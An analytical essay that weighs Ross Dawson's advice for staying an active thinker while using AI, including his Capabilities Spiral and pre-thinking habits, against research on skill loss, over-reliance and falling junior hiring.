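There is decent evidence that junior hiring has fallen. Yaraghi points to payroll records showing a relative decline of roughly 16% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumé data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. According to Yaraghi, it found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring sharply while senior employment hardly changed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6%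 in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, but is more cautious about the cause, saying AI may be partly responsible.

All these figures are about jobs, and nobody has measured the judgment of the people who would have held them. Yaraghi's forecast for the 2040s assumes that juniors won't learn much by working with AI and that firms will still depend on human judgment by then. The evidence on support agents casts doubt on the first assumption. The second is less safe than it was even two years ago, because AI forecasters have already matched a team of professionals.

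Dawson and Yaraghi describe the loss of expertise differently. Dawson calls it "the central human-capability design problem of the decade", which suggests that better-designed work could fix it. He had been interested in the question for some time, and his 2025 newsletter *The Skill Code for entry level jobs, economics of superintelligence* recommended his interview with Matt Beane, who studies how people build skill at work. Yaraghi calls it a coordination failure. A firm that trains juniors bears the cost, while its competitors can hire them afterwards, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Good habits with AI don't help a graduate whom nobody hires, so if Yaraghi is right, much of this harm lies outside the choices about intent and use that Dawson usually stresses.

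### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues give a reason to doubt that disuse weakens the mind as a whole, as the word "atrophy" suggests. Decades of research on brain training show that people who practise a mental task get better at that task but hardly improve at others. Practice seems to teach them to use their working memory or attention more efficiently without giving them more of it. The reviewers suggest that if exercise barely improves basic abilities, disuse may not easily weaken them either.

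This argument by analogy has a gap. Even if a few weeks of training on top of a normal life change very little, years of doing much less thinking could still do harm. Cash and colleagues mention that schooling appears to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities. School involves years of mental effort, some of which children are now handing to AI. The reviewers leave open whether offloading in early childhood could have a similar effect.

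For adults, the evidence supports Dawson's warning about dependence much more strongly than his warning about atrophy, if atrophy means a decline in memory and attention as well as in particular skills.

That is less comforting than it sounds, because checking an AI's work also depends on learned skill. The consultants who followed the wrong answers had good memories and attention spans, but they didn't know enough about the problem to see the mistake. People get that knowledge largely by doing the kind of work they are now handing to AI.

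## What does he advise for staying an active thinker, and does it work?

Dawson advises people to keep some of the thinking for themselves and to choose deliberately which part. He lays out the options in the Capabilities Spiral, a diagram of eight ways to work with AI, and recommends working habits in his newsletters and podcast. Nobody appears to have tested the Spiral, but experiments on similar ways of using AI give a fair idea of which advice works.

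### The Capabilities Spiral

Dawson published the Spiral in 2025 and restated it in July 2026. It arranges the eight modes by how much they develop the person. In his account, the bottom two produce results with little learning, the middle three keep the person actively thinking, and the top three increase the person's abilities over time.

The names are abstract, so here is an example (not Dawson's own) that takes one task through all eight. A city transport officer has to recommend whether to close the streets outside primary schools at drop-off time.

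At the base is *task outsourcing*, where she asks the AI for a recommendation and forwards whatever it writes. In *smart retrieval*, she asks it what happened when other cities closed streets outside schools, then works out and writes the argument herself.

In *guided drafting*, she gives the AI her position and an outline, then corrects the paragraphs it produces. In *reflective prompting*, the AI asks questions that make her examine her own thinking, such as what result would lead her to call the closures a failure, which she has to answer. In *dialectic exchange*, the AI argues the case for people on the next street, who will get the diverted traffic, and she must either rebut it or change her mind.

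In *collaborative synthesis*, she and the AI combine accident records, residents' objections and the budget into a proposal that neither started with, such as a one-term trial at three schools. She judges whether the parts fit together. *Metacognitive orchestration* means managing the whole process while monitoring her own thinking. She might have one model analyse the traffic data and another criticise her draft, weigh parents' interests against residents' herself, and stop when she notices that she is accepting suggestions without reading them. The *co-evolution flywheel* is a repeating cycle in which she and the AI both improve. When the trial ends, she compares the results with her predictions, works out where she went wrong, and adds the lesson to the notes the AI will use next time.

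When Dawson introduced the Spiral, he cautioned that it was "not really linear" and that each level suits a particular context. The example supports this. The officer who uses AI only to find evidence does more of the thinking than the one who has it draft her paragraphs, although retrieval is lower on the Spiral. Outsourcing is also sensible for the minutes of a routine meeting.

Dawson uses AI in several ways in his own work. In a 2026 podcast episode, *Marshall Kirkpatrick on cognitive levers, combinatorial possibilities, symphonic thinking, and compound learning*, he explained how he summarises research for his followers. He asks three or four AI systems for interesting recent papers, looks through the results and chooses one. A custom chatbot summarises it, and he always rewrites the summary. This is mostly retrieval and guided drafting, but he finds he learns a lot from going through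 so many papers.

His claim about the top three modes is the hardest to accept without evidence, because an officer who manages several models well may learn a lot about traffic policy or may mainly learn how to manage models.

### Dawson's working habits

Several of Dawson's habits start with dividing a task into steps. He took the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through intermediate steps before it answers. His early 2024 piece *Applying Chain-of-Thought to AI-enhanced human thinking* proposed that people could lay out their own work the same way and decide whether a person or an AI should take each step. The AI can suggest how to divide the task.

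He wrote then that LLMs were poor at sequential reasoning. They have become much better at it since, so people have less need to take over steps that a model would get wrong. The better reason to divide up a task now is that it lets people keep the steps they learn from.

Dawson is most reluctant to give AI the job of framing, which means deciding what the question is and what would count as a good answer. If the transport officer asks how to reduce congestion at the school gates, she may recommend a bigger drop-off zone, whereas asking how to get more children to walk may lead her to recommend closing the street. Dawson thinks framing is "usually best overseen by humans", with AI proposing or assessing the terms. In their summary of his interview, the hosts of Don't Stop Us Now list framing and judgment as the most important human skills and say people can now develop both faster than ever,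 though no measurements support the second claim.

There is some evidence that framing matters. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) sorted professionals by whether they or AI controlled what to work on and how to do it. They found nobody who let AI choose the work but kept control of how to do it. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that keeping control of the framing would have kept people involved in the rest of the work.

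Dawson also tells people to ask AI to challenge their thinking as well as give answers. In November 2025, in *System prompts for augmented thinking, Taylor Swift's pens, T-Bloat*, he complained that people use LLMs like a vending machine, putting in a request and taking out a product. He offered nine system prompts, or standing instructions to a chatbot, designed to make GPT-5 engage the user's thinking instead of just producing long answers. In his earlier chart of workflow roles, AI criticises, offers counter-arguments and questions assumptions. He uses another prompt, "Apply Diverse Thinking", to have the AI come up with unusual people and describe how each would approach the problem.

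He also regularly has a second model criticise and build on the first one's output. This can improve the work, but it may give the person little practice at thinking. If the officer has one model write her recommendation, a second find the faults and the first correct them, she has handed over the criticism as well as the writing. To get any practice, she has to decide which criticisms are right.

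For large volumes of work, Dawson suggested checking a sample, such as 20 outputs out of 1,000. Sampling finds common faults much better than rare ones. If 5% of the outputs contain an error, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If 1% do, the chance is only about 18%, even though the full batch contains ten bad outputs. Dawson would let either a person or another AI do the checking, depending on how critical the work is, but people only get practice if they do the checking themselves.

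These habits are linked by metacognition, or noticing and steering one's own thinking, which Dawson calls his mantra. He argues that anyone who uses AI even vaguely well already does this, because they have to consider what they should do and what the AI should do. That seems too generous, since the people in Shaw's experiments, described earlier, decided to consult the chatbot and then failed to notice when it was wrong.

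### Does the way people use AI affect what they learn?

The best test of chatbot design is the school experiment mentioned earlier, which Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The researchers gave the tutoring version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

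During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse and those who had used the tutor did about the same.

The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but students learned no more from it than from their books, even though they did far better during practice. This does not support the promise that his top three modes will make people more capable than they would otherwise have been.

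The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a similar view of AI in schools. According to Neural Horizons' *Cognitive Conversational Revolution 3*, the OECD says generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but can otherwise improve performance without a real gain in learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group completed the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant.

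The researchers also looked at how people in the assisted group had used the AI. Those who had it write all the code learned little, as did those who started with a few questions but gradually handed over everything, and those who kept asking it to fix their errors. People did much better if they had the AI generate code and then asked questions until they understood it, or if they asked for explanations along with the code. Those who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors also did much better, and only the people who delegated the whole job were faster.

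These patterns fit Dawson's general claim better than his Spiral. People who handed the whole task to the AI learned little, as he would predict. But people who kept returning to the AI with errors also learned little, despite plenty of back-and-forth, while asking about concepts resembles smart retrieval, which he ranks near the bottom. The important difference seems to be whether the person or the AI worked out the solution.

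The patterns are weaker evidence than the difference between the two main groups, because participants chose how to use the AI and each pattern describes only a handful of them. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or capable, in which case copying them might not help others much.

Dawson has shared workplace evidence in favour of active use. His *Context in Cowork, what the best AI users do, human extension* (April 2026) described an eight-month study of 2,500 employees, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG. The most effective users treated AI as a reasoning partner, but they also delegated complex objectives to it. This is evidence only about how people perform with AI's help, as is the Fortune researchers' finding that "cyborgs", professionals who give AI much of the control over how to do their work, became better at working with AI.

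A direct test of Dawson's advice would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group a chatbot with his system prompts, a second group an ordinary chatbot and a third no AI, then set everyone similar work without AI a few months later. They would also need to compare his courses with other training, since any course that makes people pay attention to their habits might help for a while.

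### Thinking before asking

Dawson's simplest advice is to think a problem through before asking AI about it. Beth Kanter, who advises nonprofits, asked in his online community how much this "pre-thinking" matters for the risks and benefits to the mind, according to his December 2025 newsletter, *Cognitive sovereignty, tools for thinking, Humans + AI skills partnerships, and more*. By April 2026 Dawson had made pre-thinking one of his frameworks, and told Marshall Kirkpatrick that even a little thought beforehand makes an enormous difference.

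His reason is that people need a reference point. If the transport officer expects closures to cut traffic near the school by about a third and the AI predicts 80%, she knows to ask where that number came from. Without her own estimate, 80% might look fine. Dawson connects this to what he calls appropriate trust, which means trusting AI enough but not too much.

Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. About 1,200 people practised maths problems, and the researchers had some try each problem before seeing the answer and others after. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation from an LLM. Everyone then took a test on new problems. The explanations helped people learn even when they saw them before trying the problems, but helped most when they tried first. Thinking first therefore seems better but not essential.

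Making people commit to an answer can also reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ways of presenting an AI's advice on changing the ingredients of a meal. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice straight away with an explanation. The study measured decisions made with AI, not whether people later became better at deciding alone.

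### When there is no time to think

The habits Dawson recommends all take effort at the moment when a chatbot would give a complete answer on request. Ten minutes of thinking before each of 30 tasks would add five hours to the day. An employee who spends that time will look slower than a colleague who doesn't, and any benefit to their skills may take years to appear.

Kirkpatrick pointed out to Dawson that letting AI take over is sometimes uniquely fast and cheap, and perhaps good enough. Dawson agreed that "you've got to choose your battles". He said that someone doing ten times as much as last week might manage to think beforehand about a tenth of it.

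This is a reasonable concession, but it makes the choice of the tenth very important, and Dawson doesn't say how to choose it. People would probably pick the tasks with the most at stake today. To keep a skill, they also need to practise on ordinary tasks, including ones the AI could do well. Juniors have more reason than experts to do this, but usually have less control over their deadlines.

People also seem unlikely to use the time AI saves them to practise. Dawson's April newsletter reported a Stanford study of more than 200,000 American households, in which generative AI made people 76% to 176% more efficient at personal digital tasks. They spent most of the time saved on leisure.

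Dawson intended the Spiral from the start to guide the design of AI systems as well as individual habits, so his approach does not rely entirely on willpower. In a March 2026 podcast episode, he said schools and employers could create conditions in which AI is more likely to benefit people's thinking. For example, a school can set work that students must do without AI, and an employer can give juniors time to attempt a task before they see the AI's version.

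### Tools that make people think

Product design can help because it affects what people do when they are not thinking about their habits. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika argue that an AI tool can automate a task or collaborate with an expert on it, but can't do both at once. Tools that fail to automate a task also make bad collaborators, because they get in the way of the expert's skill. By this argument, adding an "approve" button to a system built to do the whole job would not be enough to keep a person thinking.

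Researchers have been working on alternatives, including at the Tools for Thought workshop at CHI 2025, a leading conference on how people use computers. Dawson recommended the workshop's findings to his readers. In *AI as Tool for Thought* (2025), researcher Advait Sarkar says the problem is that people become "intellectual tourists" who visit ideas without inhabiting them. He also cites studies in which people using AI collectively produced a narrower range of ideas than people working without it.

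One design he has helped test adds "provocations", short notes that criticise an AI's suggestions or offer alternatives. If the transport officer asked for a shortlist of schools for her trial, she might see a note that ranking them by accident numbers favours large schools, with a suggestion to use accidents per pupil instead. In *It Makes You Think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues asked 24 people to use AI to draw up shortlists, with and without these notes, and found that the notes could prompt people to think critically about both the AI's suggestions and their own reasoning.

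The study was small and did not test what people could do later without the tool. The researchers also found that the urgency of the task affected how people experienced the notes. So this kind of design does not solve the problem of deadlines, since a user in a hurry can still ignore a good criticism.

Companies may also have little reason to sell such tools. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to reduce over-reliance. A company that competes on user satisfaction could lose customers by making them think, even if the thinking would benefit them. The designs also tended to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

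Schools and employers are in a better position to choose these designs, because they can care about what someone will be able to do next year. But they would also have to allow time for the extra thinking, because the transport officer can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab if her recommendation is due in ten minutes.
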